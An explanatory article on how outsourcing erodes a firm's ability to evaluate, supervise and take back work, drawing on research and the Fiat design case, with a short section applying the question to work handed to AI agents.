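# Loss of in-house capability after outsourcing IT and engineering work, and what it implies for work given to AI agents

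## What does it mean for a firm to be hollowed out?

Outsourcing means that a firm, the client, pays an outside organisation, the supplier, to do work that the client's own staff did or could do. Companies outsource payroll, data centres, customer support, software development, parts manufacturing and sometimes the design of whole products. They usually want lower costs or skills they lack, and they often get them. But some clients have found, years into a contract, that nobody on their own staff understood the work well enough to judge it, direct it or do it again. Critics have called such firms "hollow" since the 1980s, while others have doubted that the danger is large.

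The meaning of "outsourcing" is slightly imprecise. Singh and Zack (2006), in *Information Technology Outsourcing*, follow an earlier definition that limits it to services that a company currently provides for itself or that most organisations normally provide for themselves. By this definition, a carmaker that subcontracts some of its assembly is outsourcing, but one that hires an auditor is not, because almost every company buys its auditing. What counts as outsourcing also changes over time. As late as 1966 the US Naval Academy ran its own dairy to supply its midshipmen with milk, but today nobody would describe buying milk as outsourcing. This matters here because once a whole industry has stopped doing a kind of work, hardly anyone still counts the missing skill as a loss.

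### Three abilities that a client can lose

A hollowed-out firm still sells its product or service but has lost the in-house capability to evaluate, supervise or take back the outsourced work behind it. In-house capability is what a firm's own people can do without the supplier. Evaluating the work means judging, for example, whether a program is fit to release or a quoted price is reasonable. Supervising it means directing it while it is under way, which includes noticing mistakes before they become expensive. Taking it back, or backsourcing, means bringing it back to the firm's own staff.

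A firm can keep one of these abilities and lose another, as an invented example shows. A parcel company has six programmers, who wrote the software that plans its drivers' routes. It hires a supplier to maintain the software. Five of the programmers leave, most of them to work for the supplier, and one, Ana, stays. Every month she runs the newest version on the previous month's deliveries, compares the results with the routes that experienced drivers would choose, and sends back any version that adds miles. She catches real faults this way. Five years later the supplier doubles its price, and the company looks into doing the work itself. It can't, because the supplier has rewritten most of the program, and only people who work elsewhere know the reasons for hundreds of odd rules in it (no van on the hospital road before nine, for example).

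This company can still evaluate the software, but it can't take it back without hiring a new team and starting over. It can only partly supervise the supplier, because Ana can say what she wants but can't judge whether a proposed redesign will deliver it. The company is hollow in one respect, and it might reasonably live with that if another supplier could step in. Losing Ana would be worse, because the company would then have no way of noticing that the routes had got longer. She and her monthly test are its retained capability, meaning the skills and staff that a client deliberately keeps after outsourcing.

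### The "hollow corporation" of 1986

*Business Week* brought the worry to a wide public by devoting much of its issue of 3 March 1986 to what it called the hollow corporation. Members of Congress had the articles printed in the Congressional Record the next day and again on 26 March, according to GovInfo's index entry for *BUSINESS WEEK (magazine)*. Fujiwara (1999) summarizes them in detail in *hollow corporationの多面性* ("The Many Sides of the Hollow Corporation"). The magazine used the term for manufacturers that made little or nothing themselves. They bought goods from other companies and profited from design, distribution and other functions. General Electric, for example, imported $1.4 billion of consumer electronics from Asia in 1985 to sell under its own name. Lewis Galoob Toys sold $58 million of toys a year with 115 employees. Outside inventors supplied most of its ideas, outside specialists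 did most of the design, and contractors in Hong Kong made the toys.

Most of the issue concerned the national economy: wages, growth and America's trade with Japan. It accepted that outsourcing could make complete sense for an individual company but argued that the sum of such decisions would ruin the country. A few of the people quoted also saw harm to the company itself. A senior vice president of IBM warned that firms that kept relying on outside sourcing would understand less and less about how to use new technology and would end up unable to design. Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, held that the largest technical advances come from the experience of continued production, not from university laboratories. Some suppliers had also learned the business and then entered it. Tektronix, an American maker of electronic instruments, had bought 20-inch colour displays from Seiko, which was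 by then selling its own model for 20 per cent less.

Others in the same pages thought the trend was healthy, or at least unavoidable. Robert Lipsey, an economist at the City University of New York, cited American multinationals as firms that had adapted well to foreign competition. Some experts dismissed the loss of manufacturing skill as a minor handicap. The economist Murray Weidenbaum rejected the idea of hollowing out in the title of his 1990 pamphlet, *The Myth of the Hollowed-Out Corporation*.

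Thirteen years later, Fujiwara did not think that events had clearly proved the magazine right. Parts of American manufacturing had recovered, and by the late 1990s the fast, loosely connected firms that had worried the magazine's writers had beaten the big integrated Japanese ones, though he added that other causes needed to be examined. This is evidence against the magazine's prediction about the economy, but it is weaker evidence about the IBM executive's claim, because an economy can flourish while particular firms in it lose the ability to design things.

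The debate also confused two separate decisions. Offshoring means moving work to another country, while outsourcing means hiring another firm to do it. A firm can do either without the other, for example by building its own factory in Malaysia or by hiring a software house across the street. A viewpoint article in the Los Angeles Times, *The Dark Side of Offshore Manufacturing*, reported that imports of foreign-made products with some American components rose from $1 billion in 1966 to nearly $40 billion in 1987. But that figure left out goods that foreign suppliers made for American businesses, which accounted for a good deal of the outsourcing. An IndustryWeek article on IBM and Lenovo objects to the same confusion, saying that critics argue about jobs lost to low-wage countries and overlook the design and production knowledge that passes to the subcontractor. Losing that knowledge can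 hollow out a firm even when the subcontractor is in the next town.

### Kodak hands over its computers

The 1986 examples were mostly televisions, toys and machine parts. Information technology (IT) came later, although firms had bought computing from outside since at least the mid-1960s, when service bureaus ran payroll and ledgers, mainly for small and medium-sized customers. In 1989 the photography company Eastman Kodak handed its data centre, telecommunications and personal computers to IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation and Businessland. *How to Manage an IT Outsourcing Alliance* (McFarlan and Nolan, 1995) describes the decision as a wake-up call for heads of IT departments. McFarlan and Nolan watched Kodak's head of IT explain it at conferences to openly hostile audiences of her peers. Years later, some of those peers were still pointing out with relief that only one of the three contracts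 had been free of problems, though it was by far the largest.

Many of the people who had worked on Kodak's systems moved to the supplier along with the machines. Computer Weekly reports that IBM's part of the deal transferred hundreds of Kodak staff to an IBM subsidiary. Such transfers became a normal part of large contracts, but not every client transferred everyone. When the defence manufacturer General Dynamics outsourced its IT, it kept 800 systems people who worked on the computers built into its products. McFarlan and Nolan also noticed that the in-house IT department was "already a selector of code rather than a developer", because companies had turned to packaged software and by then wrote very little of the code they used.

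Other firms quickly followed Kodak. *From the Vendor's Perspective* (Levina and Ross, 2003) cites growth of about 20 per cent a year after the Kodak deal and worldwide spending of almost $64 billion in 2001. *Diffusion of Information Technology Outsourcing* (Loh and Venkatraman, 1992) fitted diffusion models, which describe how an innovation spreads through a population, to a sample of American outsourcing contracts. Imitation among the client firms explained the spread better than outside influence did. This suggests that many of them did not look very hard at what they in particular stood to lose, although copying another firm can still be a good decision.

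### Core competence, and two conclusions from it

The central term in this discussion, "core competence", comes from *The Core Competence of the Corporation*, a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article by the strategy scholars C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel. They used it to mean what an organisation has learned collectively, above all about coordinating different production skills and combining several technologies. They saw a company as a stock of skills from which many products can be developed. They warned that outsourcing may be a shortcut to a competitive product while doing little to build the skills that future products will need.

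Bettis, Bradley and Hamel (1992) took the warning further in *Outsourcing and industrial decline*, blaming improper outsourcing for part of the continuing decline of many Western firms. They argued that managers outsource in small steps, each of which may make economic sense, but that the whole series may surrender the business's capability to compete. *Business Week* had described sensible decisions by companies that added up to a disaster for the country, whereas here the disaster falls on the company that makes the decisions.

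Singh and Zack offer what is probably the simplest explanation of how a series of correct decisions can produce a wrong result. The standard comparison weighs the cost of doing the work in-house against the supplier's price plus the cost of writing contracts and monitoring the supplier. It omits two costs. The client loses what its own people would have learned by doing the work, and if it ever wants the knowledge the supplier has gained, it must pay to bring that knowledge back, so far as it can be moved at all. Both costs are hard to estimate, so managers tend to leave them out. When every decision in a series omits the same cost, the overall result can be wrong even if each decision was otherwise calculated correctly.

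James Brian Quinn was the best-known advocate of the opposing case, though he also started from the idea that a firm should know what it is best at. Quinn, Doorley and Paquette (1990), in *Technology in Services*, argued that as factories everywhere automate, most of a product's value is added outside the step that turns raw material into a usable object. If so, a company that makes nothing may have given up little. Quinn and Hilmer (1994), in *Strategic Outsourcing*, advised firms to concentrate on a few core competencies where they can be pre-eminent, and to outsource other activities for which they have neither a critical need nor special capabilities. They argued that a firm that does this can invest only in what it does best, which helps it defend its market. It also benefits from suppliers' investments and inventions that it could never afford to duplicate, and carries less risk when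 technology changes quickly. Their examples were Nike, which outsourced all its shoe production and grew 20 per cent a year for most of a decade, and Apple, which outsourced 70 per cent of the manufacturing costs and components of the Apple II.

Quinn (1999), in *Strategic Outsourcing: Leveraging Knowledge Capabilities*, extended the argument to knowledge work. A specialist supplier can spend more on training and software than nearly any client's internal department, and can hire better people by paying them more. It also sees the problems of many customers. Dell Computer left nearly all its component design and software to suppliers, and sold $700,000 of computers per employee.

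An advocate picked these success stories, so they show that large-scale outsourcing can work, but not how often it does. Nike also outsourced less than it first appears. It still made the key technical components of its Air cushioning system, did its own research and development, and posted its own people at its foreign suppliers' sites, so it kept much of its ability to evaluate and supervise.

Quinn and his critics describe the same shift in learning from clients to suppliers, which happens because suppliers take over work that clients used to do. Quinn emphasizes the knowledge suppliers gain, while his critics emphasize what clients lose. They disagree about whether the client will need that knowledge later. Quinn says it won't if the activity was never core. Singh and Zack reply that firms misjudge what is core, and that IT is especially easy to misjudge because it runs through nearly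 every process in a company. A firm that outsources an apparently minor part of IT may weaken related skills that it meant to keep.

### Some terms for what a firm knows

The underlying question in this disagreement is how much a firm can still know about a task after it stops doing it. Part of the difficulty is learning by doing, the skill people gain from performing a task but not from reading about it or managing it. Three other ideas recur in the research.

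Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may be able to hear that a pump is about to fail, but a maintenance manual covers only some of what she knows.

Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. It depends on what the firm already knows, so a client with no database specialists will have trouble telling whether a supplier's new database is an improvement.

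Component knowledge is knowing how a part works, and architectural knowledge is knowing how the parts affect one another. A carmaker can safely buy brakes from a firm that understands brakes better, but somebody still has to know what heavier brakes will do to the suspension. Boeing had this kind of problem on a much larger scale with its 787 airliner.

### Why the question has come up again

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work, such as writing and running code, with limited human direction. Companies now give agents software work that employees or contractors used to do, and at some companies agents write a growing share of the code. As with outsourcing, the firm's own staff no longer do the work, but the firm remains responsible to its customers for the result. Unlike a contractor, an agent has no staff whom the firm could hire back. Managers and researchers have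 therefore begun to ask, as earlier writers did about suppliers, whether the people who remain will still be able to evaluate the work, supervise it and take it back.

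## How does handing over work erode the ability to judge it?

When a client signs an outsourcing contract, the people who used to do the work are often still around and can see what is wrong with a supplier's proposal. The client usually loses that understanding step by step over the following years, without anyone there having to intend it.

### From the handover to the late fault

A firm that outsources a task also loses the chance to learn from it. Becker and Zirpoli (2011) make this point about design work in *Beyond product architecture*, where choosing who does a task also means choosing who learns from it. The client's engineers keep the skill they have, but they no longer run into the small problems that used to add to it.

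After the handover, some skilled staff transfer to the supplier, as hundreds did at Kodak, and others leave later because the interesting work is elsewhere. Those who stay often become contract managers, who spend their days on schedules and invoices. Their eventual replacements have never done the work. Windrum, Reinstaller and Bull (2008) point out in *The outsourcing productivity paradox* that IT clients lose skills through staff turnover and also because technology keeps advancing beyond what their staff know, so even a client that keeps all its experts can fall behind. Both problems make the contract harder and more expensive to monitor.

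By this stage the client's component knowledge has started to decay. The client must still write specifications, but it no longer quite knows what the supplier needs to be told. In *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing*, Zirpoli and Becker traced the remaining steps at Fiat, where vague and incomplete specifications early in a project led to expensive redesign and delay.

Suppose the invented parcel company from the previous section buys electric vans, and Ana, its one remaining programmer, asks the supplier to plan routes for vans with a range of 120 miles. The program stores a single fixed range for each van and ignores the weather. Ana would have remembered this when she worked on the program every day, but she hasn't opened the code in five years. The supplier builds exactly what she asked for, and the new version passes her monthly test in June. In January the cold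 shortens the vans' range, and several of them stop with parcels still on board. Although Ana was careful and the supplier was honest, neither knew enough about the other's work to ask about winter.

The evidence for the last steps in this chain, from vague specifications to late faults, comes mostly from case histories, especially Fiat's. Researchers have studied the earlier steps more widely, along with the underlying claim that a client needs to understand work it doesn't do.

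### Why judging takes knowledge of the work

That claim goes back to *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), which drew on earlier findings that firms with their own research and development (R&D) made better use of outside information. In-house R&D therefore produces both inventions and people who can understand other firms' inventions.

If this is right, a client that knows less also learns less from each conversation with its supplier, so the knowledge gap between them can widen faster than it would from lost practice alone.

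In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied the control systems of aircraft engines, which combine several technologies from several suppliers. They concluded that the firm that puts such a product together needs to know more than its own production requires. The technologies improve at different speeds, so parts that matched last year may not match next year. The parts also affect one another in ways that nobody can fully predict when the firm divides up the work. For example, a new electronic controller could react faster than the fuel pump it controls. Both makers may have met their specifications, and only a firm that understands both parts is likely to foresee the problem.

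What a firm makes and what it knows are separate decisions. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) complain in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* that writers on "make or buy" decisions usually assume the second follows automatically from the first. Charles Fine and Daniel Whitney drew a similar distinction in 1996. They thought it fairly safe for a firm to depend on a supplier for capacity, meaning that it could do the work itself but lacks the time, money or space, and distinguished this from depending on a supplier for knowledge the firm doesn't have. In their example, Toyota had long relied on its affiliate Denso for knowledge of electronics. As electronics became more important to cars, Toyota began to develop some electronic systems itself while still buying from Denso.

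### What suppliers noticed about their customers

Takeishi (2002), in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, tested whether a client's knowledge affects the work it gets back. He studied Japanese carmakers, which commonly set the requirements for a component and leave the detailed design to a supplier. He surveyed the suppliers because a firm that designs brakes for five carmakers can compare how much each of them knows about brakes. Nine suppliers each described a recent project for each of several customers, 45 projects in all. The engineer in charge of each project rated how much the carmaker's engineers knew about 18 aspects of the component and how good the finished design was. Takeishi compared each project only with the same supplier's other projects, so that differences in ability between suppliers would not distort the results.

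Carmakers that knew more got better designs, even after controlling for how often carmaker and supplier met and how early they began solving problems together. In ordinary projects, the carmaker's architectural knowledge mattered more, while the effect of its component knowledge was about half as large and not statistically significant. This makes sense, because a brake supplier already knows about brakes but can't know as much about the car. When a project used technology that was new to the supplier, however, the carmaker's component knowledge mattered more. A sales manager at one supplier said that a carmaker that had handed over more design work lacked the knowledge to evaluate the newest components and always fitted them later than its leading competitors did.

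The suppliers in the study chose which projects to report, and the same engineer rated both the carmaker's knowledge and the quality of the result, so a pleasant collaboration may have raised both scores. With only 45 projects, the difference between ordinary and innovative work is suggestive at best. Still, suppliers have little reason to flatter customers in a confidential survey, and comparing projects within each supplier rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

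A second survey, from March 1999, bears more directly on erosion. Takeishi reports that carmakers knew less about a component when suppliers did the detailed design than when they did it themselves. They also knew somewhat less about how the component fitted into the car, although fitting it in was still their job. He suggests that in a product like a car the two kinds of knowledge are partly intertwined. Because the survey compares different arrangements at one moment, it can't rule out that carmakers had handed over the parts they already understood least. But one carmaker's engineer said that after his company shifted some design work to suppliers, it got very good designs for a few years. Then, he said, his colleagues' knowledge faded, and the designs stopped improving as much as the company had hoped.

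By that account, the early results of an outsourcing contract may be the best it ever produces, so they may be a poor guide to how it will turn out. In the first years the client has both the supplier's skill and the skill its own staff still have from doing the work themselves.

### Why documents and meetings do not replace practice

The obvious remedy is to have the supplier write everything down and to meet often. Both help, but neither fully replaces doing the work.

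Some of the missing knowledge is tacit. Zirpoli and Becker give the example of fitting components together into a car that doesn't vibrate at high speed, which they say engineers can learn only by doing it. A manual can record the stiffness of the mountings the engineers finally chose, but it will probably leave out the six they tried first, which a later engineer may need to know about to judge a new proposal. Documents also help only readers with enough background to follow them, so they become less useful to the client as its absorptive capacity falls. Writing them takes time too, and Takeishi found that engineers under pressure to finish a current project easily neglected this work.

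Many companies put their own engineers and the supplier's in the same office, hoping that knowledge will spread. Zirpoli and Becker observed that it doesn't when the client's engineers are busy managing the project, such as checking when a dashboard will arrive, and never get into a serious technical discussion about its design. Frequent visits were associated with better designs in Takeishi's data, so meetings can improve the current product while doing little for the client's ability to judge the next one.

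One carmaker in Takeishi's sample had more component and architectural knowledge than the others, although it used the same suppliers. Its engineers who were new to a component read design standards and reports that their predecessors had written, and took internal classes. The company also moved engineers between related components, and it refused to promote those who had never moved unless they had chosen a separate career as specialists. All of the engineers Takeishi surveyed there had designed something related to their current component, compared with half at one rival. Another carmaker told him that its engineers learned about a new component from suppliers, but he doubted that this could teach them enough to evaluate those suppliers.

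Takeishi admits that it is less clear how the engineers at the better carmaker learned about parts they didn't design. His interviews suggested that they questioned suppliers harder, solved problems jointly with them, and used "shadow engineering", in which the client's engineers do part of the supplier's task themselves. Shadow engineering gives those engineers practice on a small scale. In an earlier article on the same industry, *Bridging inter- and intra-firm boundaries* (2001), he concluded more generally that outsourcing doesn't work well without extensive effort inside the client.

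### How fast does skill fade?

Economists have measured a similar loss in factories. Workers who build the same aircraft repeatedly need fewer hours for each one, a decline called a learning curve. If production slows, the hours can rise again, which economists call organisational forgetting. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and estimated that the company's stock of experience shrank by about 4 per cent a month, or nearly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a firm that stopped production altogether would have less than a tenth of its experience left after five years.

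That estimate may be too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. When the three added parts shortages, strikes and other disruptions to the calculation, these explained most of the rise in costs, and forgetting explained much less. After strikes at both companies, costs soon returned to their usual level.

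The reply attributes this quick recovery to supervisors and managers taking the workers' places on the production line during a strike, which kept some practice within the organisation. A client that outsources a task completely has no staff practising it, and that gap may last ten years. The reply therefore casts doubt on the speed of forgetting at Lockheed, but it is consistent with the idea that continued practice prevents forgetting.

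Both studies also measure the cost of doing a job, not the ability to judge someone else's work, which may fade more slowly. A pianist who hasn't played for ten years can still hear a wrong note, but she may have trouble saying whether an unfamiliar piece is playable.

A small calculation shows why the details matter. The numbers here are invented. Let K be the client's skill, starting at 1, and let s be the share of the work it still does in house. Each year the client forgets a fifth of its skill and gains some back through practice:

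K next year = 0.8K + 0.2s

K stays at 1 for a client that keeps all the work (s = 1) but falls to 0.33 after five years for one that keeps none. Keeping a tenth of the work raises the five-year value only to about 0.39.

But this formula assumes that every hour of practice teaches the same amount. Clement quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1962 that people learn sharply less from each further repetition of essentially the same problem. If so, the first tenth of the work teaches far more than a tenth of what there is to learn. One simple way to model this is to replace s with its square root, which makes K about 0.54 after five years. Some skills may instead need a minimum of practice before they develop at all, for example because instructive failures are rare. Replacing s with its square roughly models this.

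| Share of work kept | Yearly gain from practice | Skill after 5 years | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One tenth | 0.2s (in proportion) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| One tenth | 0.2√s (early practice teaches most) | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| One tenth | 0.2s² (early practice teaches little) | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Whether a little practice is enough therefore depends on the shape of the learning curve. In the long run, a client that keeps a tenth of the work retains about a third of its original skill under one curve and almost none under another. Which tenth it keeps probably matters too. Arrow's remark is about repeated problems, and a client that keeps only the easy, repetitive jobs will soon have learned all it can from them while the supplier does the difficult ones.

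### A model of how much to outsource

*A Learning Model of Information Technology Outsourcing* (Cha, Pingry and Thatcher, 2009) examines what share of its IT a client should outsource under different assumptions about how the client gains and loses knowledge. The model separates production knowledge, which is knowing how to do the IT work, from coordination knowledge, which is knowing how to manage it. Having more coordination knowledge makes dealing with the supplier cheaper. A client that outsources loses some production knowledge, and its coordination knowledge then declines as well. The client may also gain production knowledge from the supplier.

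If the client can't learn enough from the supplier, it does best to keep all the work or outsource all of it, depending on how fast its coordination knowledge depreciates. Rapid depreciation presumably favours keeping the work, because the supplier becomes steadily more expensive to manage. If the client can learn a good deal from the supplier, it does best to outsource only part of the work, and how much again depends on how fast its coordination knowledge depreciates.

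In the model, a mixture of in-house and outsourced work is the right choice only for clients that learn substantially from their suppliers. For some clients, complete outsourcing is best despite the skill they lose, so the common advice to keep a little of everything doesn't suit every firm. A firm can reasonably decide that a skill isn't worth maintaining. But to use the model for that decision, it would need to know how fast its own coordination knowledge fades, and few firms have any figure for that.

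### Do modular products need less knowledge?

The argument so far relies heavily on cars and aircraft engines, whose parts strongly affect one another. Many products are more modular, meaning their parts interact only through fixed connections. The owner of a desktop computer can replace its hard drive without knowing how either drive works, because both fit the same socket and exchange data by the same rules.

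Becker and Zirpoli set out what this would imply. The client defines the connections between modules and hands each module to a specialist, who can solve problems inside it without disturbing anyone else. The client then needs architectural knowledge but very little component knowledge. On this view, the decay described above is real but mostly harmless, because the client no longer uses the knowledge it loses. This is surely partly right. The invented parcel company could buy its street maps from another firm and switch to a competitor next year without knowing how either one surveys a road.

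Becker and Zirpoli give three reasons why dividing a complex product into parts and outsourcing them often fails. The parts are rarely fully independent, and managing their interactions takes knowledge of the parts themselves. Technologies also change, so a division that made sense ten years ago may now be wrong, and a client that knows only the old division will have trouble noticing. Finally, nobody yet understands how a new technology will interact with the rest of the product, which fits Takeishi's finding that component knowledge matters most in innovative projects.

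Lee and Veloso's patent study, *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty*, supports the last two reasons. It covers car emission controls from 1970 to 1998, when the American government repeatedly set standards that existing technology couldn't meet. They used these rules to separate times of high and low uncertainty, and sorted patents by whether they concerned a component or the way components fit together. Their related paper, *Knowledge-partitioning and inter-firm innovation*, reports that carmakers extended their own research into components whenever they faced uncertain tasks. Leaving components to suppliers suited times of low uncertainty, but the carmakers evidently didn't think it was enough when the problem changed. A client that has lost its knowledge of components can't quickly extend its research in this way.

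A client may need its own knowledge even when the product is modular. Takeishi expected that buyers of modular products would need to know less, but he noted that Brusoni and Prencipe had found the buyer's knowledge to be very important for these products too. A client can also misjudge how modular its product is, which Zirpoli and Becker describe as one of the mistakes behind Fiat's troubles in the late 1990s.

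## What did Fiat lose by outsourcing design, and how did it recover?

In the late 1980s the Italian carmaker Fiat designed about 70 per cent of the value of its cars itself. By the mid-1990s its suppliers designed 70 per cent, and for some models 85 per cent. *The (vertical) network firm as a political coalition* (Whitford and Zirpoli, 2009) describes how Fiat went from being the most self-sufficient of Europe's big carmakers to the least in about ten years. Fiat then came close to bankruptcy and recovered, partly by relearning how to design cars.

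Zirpoli and Becker's *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* draws on 79 interviews conducted between 1997 and 2008 at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its suppliers. The researchers could therefore compare what Fiat's engineers and the suppliers' engineers told them about the same work.

The 85 per cent figure is a peak, and it includes design work by parts makers that Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli. Some of the work outsourced by the carmaker therefore stayed within the Fiat group.

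### The car as a set of modules

Fiat's managers wanted to spend less on research facilities and to use suppliers' knowledge of new technologies, especially electronics. They expected modularity to make outsourcing design safe, with suppliers designing the modules and Fiat assembling them. Management scholars were recommending this approach in the 1990s, and computer makers already used it.

Fiat outsourced the design of brakes, airbags, air conditioning, dashboards and most other systems, but continued to design its engines, sheet metal and chassis. The published accounts disagree about whether it outsourced suspensions. Fiat no longer had any dashboard designers, only engineers who dealt with the dashboard supplier.

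As a precaution, Fiat set up a unit in 1996 to develop some 70 types of component, from anti-lock brakes to wheels, before any particular car needed them. The unit could have kept component knowledge inside the firm, but it handed around 80 per cent of the components to outside developers, according to Becker and Zirpoli in *Organising new product development* (2003). They warned that Fiat was in danger of hollowing out its knowledge. They wrote this before Fiat changed course, so their diagnosis didn't depend on managers' later regrets.

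### Vague specifications and expensive corrections

Zirpoli and Becker trace the trouble to four causes, each leading to the next. Fiat assumed that a car was more modular than it is, so it relied too much on standard connections between parts to make the whole car work. Because it had outsourced entire systems, its engineers no longer learned by designing them and gradually lost their knowledge of components.

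Electronics made the first mistake worse, because Fiat was outsourcing components just as they became harder to develop separately. Engineers had once designed the fuel system, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a supplier could develop the catalytic converter more or less alone. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors. A computer uses the sensor's readings of the exhaust gas to adjust the fuel going into the engine, which changes the exhaust gas in turn. Becker and Zirpoli explain that carmakers then had to understand both the whole system and its components.

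Some 3,200 people worked on Fiat's new-car projects. The engineers among them often had only a vague idea of how to design the components they had to fit together, and their early specifications were vague too. Suppose an engineer who has never designed a dashboard tells the supplier what it should look like and cost, but doesn't think to mention how hot the ducts behind it will get. The first prototype warps, and the two companies have to redesign the part while arguing about who pays. Fiat's actual projects often went through similar redesign, haggling and delay.

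Buyers saw few of the technical problems, because Fiat usually fixed them before a car went on sale. But the fixes were so expensive, and delayed the cars so long, that Fiat lost money even on some models that sold well. Anyone who judged Fiat by its finished cars could have missed the loss of capability for years.

Whitford and Zirpoli also describe a supplier that was responsible for the system that protects the people inside the car, although it didn't control all the parts involved and knew little about the chassis or the engine layout, which also affect what happens in a crash. After an important model passed a frontal crash test, the supplier's staff met Fiat's engineers to work out what they could reuse in the next car, and they discovered that nobody understood why the system had worked. The test gave Fiat a clear result for this car but no good grounds for expecting the next one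 to pass. Fiat took back responsibility for the system as a whole and left the supplier to develop parts. The supplier preferred this, since the extra responsibility hadn't been profitable.

Fiat's research centres still employed engineers who understood components in depth, but the people who guided suppliers from day to day on the car projects lacked that knowledge. A company can apparently employ the experts it needs and still leave decisions to people without that expertise.

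Outsourcing was only one of Fiat's problems, and Whitford and Zirpoli put more weight on a conflict between its engineers and its purchasing department. The engineers wanted to work closely with technically strong suppliers, while the purchasing department wanted low prices and insisted on choosing many of the subcontractors. One leading supplier therefore avoided investing in complete modules for Fiat. A purchasing alliance with General Motors in 2000 made suppliers more wary. Each car's project team ended up making separate arrangements with its own suppliers. A later chief technology officer took several models apart and said that nobody could have guessed from the components that the same firm had made them. Better-informed engineers might have prevented some of this waste, but probably not all.

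### "No money and no time"

By the early 2000s Fiat's managers saw that they needed to regain the lost skills. But the company was in financial crisis, its range of models was shrinking, and it had to bring out new cars quickly. One manager told the researchers in 2006 that Fiat should have reversed its strategy but had "no money and no time". Bringing design work back in-house would have taken both, because Fiat would have had to hire engineers and wait for them to learn its cars.

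Fiat brought some design work back in-house, so Zirpoli and Becker slightly overstate the case when they present its recovery as one without backsourcing. According to Becker and Zirpoli, Fiat hired people with the missing skills, moved staff more often between its research centres, its engineering department and Magneti Marelli, and cut the share of design that it outsourced from 85 per cent to about 50 per cent. Some work came back by accident, because Fiat had to buy a few failing suppliers whose collapse could have stopped its factories. But Fiat couldn't afford enough engineers to design every important system for every new car.

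### Two questions about each component

In 2005, after appointing a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer, Fiat changed how it decided what to outsource. It had previously looked mainly at costs and at what suppliers could offer. Now it asked how much each component affected what customers value most in the car, such as comfort or handling, and how strongly the component interacted with the rest of the car. Zirpoli and Becker give a sourcing rule and an example for each combination of answers.

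| | Weak interaction with the rest of the car | Strong interaction with the rest of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect on what customers value | Outsource with broad specifications (air conditioning) | Design jointly, with the supplier holding the component knowledge (safety system) |
| Large effect on what customers value | Outsource with very detailed specifications (brakes) | Design in house (suspension and handling) |

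At one extreme, a supplier can develop an air conditioner from a rough description. At the other, the suspension largely determines how a car feels to drive, and it interacts with so much else that no specification written in advance is likely to be enough.

Under the rule for brakes, somebody at Fiat had to write very detailed specifications, and vague specifications were what had caused the trouble. Fiat could therefore outsource the design of brakes only if it still had people who knew a good deal about them.

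The grid is also debatable. Zirpoli and Becker mention safety among the things customers value most, yet they put the safety system in the row for components with a small effect. The answers also depend on the type of car. Fiat designed the suspension itself for sports cars, whose buyers care about handling, but not for small, economical cars.

### One car to learn from, several to hand over

Even with these rules, Fiat had too few engineers to do all the in-house work on every project, so it varied the division of labour from one car to the next. Previously it had outsourced the same systems every time, so its engineers never designed a dashboard. Now they designed all the key systems of one car, the "template", including its dashboard. Suppliers could then develop later cars of the same type, the "derivatives", from it. Fiat planned to launch 23 new models by 2010, of which six were templates.

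A template is a car that Fiat sells, so its engineers face the same deadlines and compromises as on any other project. While designing it, they also settle on standard solutions, such as a suspension layout for small cars or a way of sealing the doors of luxury cars. The developers of a derivative reuse these solutions by fitting the same parts or scaling the design up or down. They can also look at the finished template, which makes it much clearer what Fiat wants.

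Suppliers work on both kinds of project, but their role differs. On a template, they offer new ideas, and Fiat is responsible for making everything work together. On a derivative, they take over that responsibility but follow Fiat's technical rules, and Fiat doesn't ask them to innovate. Fiat also introduced a type of contract that paid suppliers to teach its engineers specific things, whereas earlier contracts had paid for engineering hours or a finished component. This gave suppliers a reason to share knowledge that had been worth more to them if they kept it to themselves.

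Zirpoli and Becker conclude that learning once in a while can be enough. The invented formula from the previous section, in which a firm forgets a fifth of its skill each year, shows when that might be true. If Fiat designs a whole dashboard every fourth year and outsources the rest, its skill eventually swings between about 0.17 and 0.34 of the original level, and averages 0.25. If it instead does a quarter of the work every year, its skill settles at 0.50 when most of the learning comes from the first part of the work, but at only 0.06 when the first part teaches little. Concentrating the practice in one project is better only when doing a small part of the job teaches very little. Car design may well be like that, because an engineer who designs only a corner of a dashboard won't see how the whole dashboard affects the rest of the car.

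Four years may be an optimistic interval, however. Fiat made one template for each type of car, and the one for mid-sized family cars lasted about ten years. An engineer who worked only on those cars would have had long gaps between templates, so the system presumably depended on moving engineers between types of car.

### What the Bravo's 18 months can show

The main result Zirpoli and Becker report is faster development. Fiat developed the Bravo, a family car, in 18 months, compared with 26 for the Stilo. They give similar figures for the Lancia Delta and the Dodge Dart.

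These figures are weak evidence that Fiat's engineers had become more capable. The Stilo was a new design and the template for the Bravo, which reused much of it, so almost any carmaker would expect the Bravo to take less time. The Stilo also came out in 2001, four years before Fiat adopted the template system, so that system can hardly have given the Stilo's engineers the broad practice that templates are supposed to provide. A better test would compare the Stilo with the Giulietta, the next template for cars of that size. Zirpoli and Becker say that templates also reached the market faster than before, but the comparison they give in months is between a template and its derivative. The Giulietta cost more to develop than the derivatives did, as one would expect if Fiat did most of its learning on templates.

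Computer simulation may also explain the improvement, because it lets engineers test a design without building an expensive prototype. Becker and Zirpoli call it a key factor in making the new system workable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* reports that a carmaker it calls Alpha, apparently Fiat, increased the number of its own staff with simulation skills. The evidence covers one firm and has no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from simulation, reused parts or better-informed engineers.

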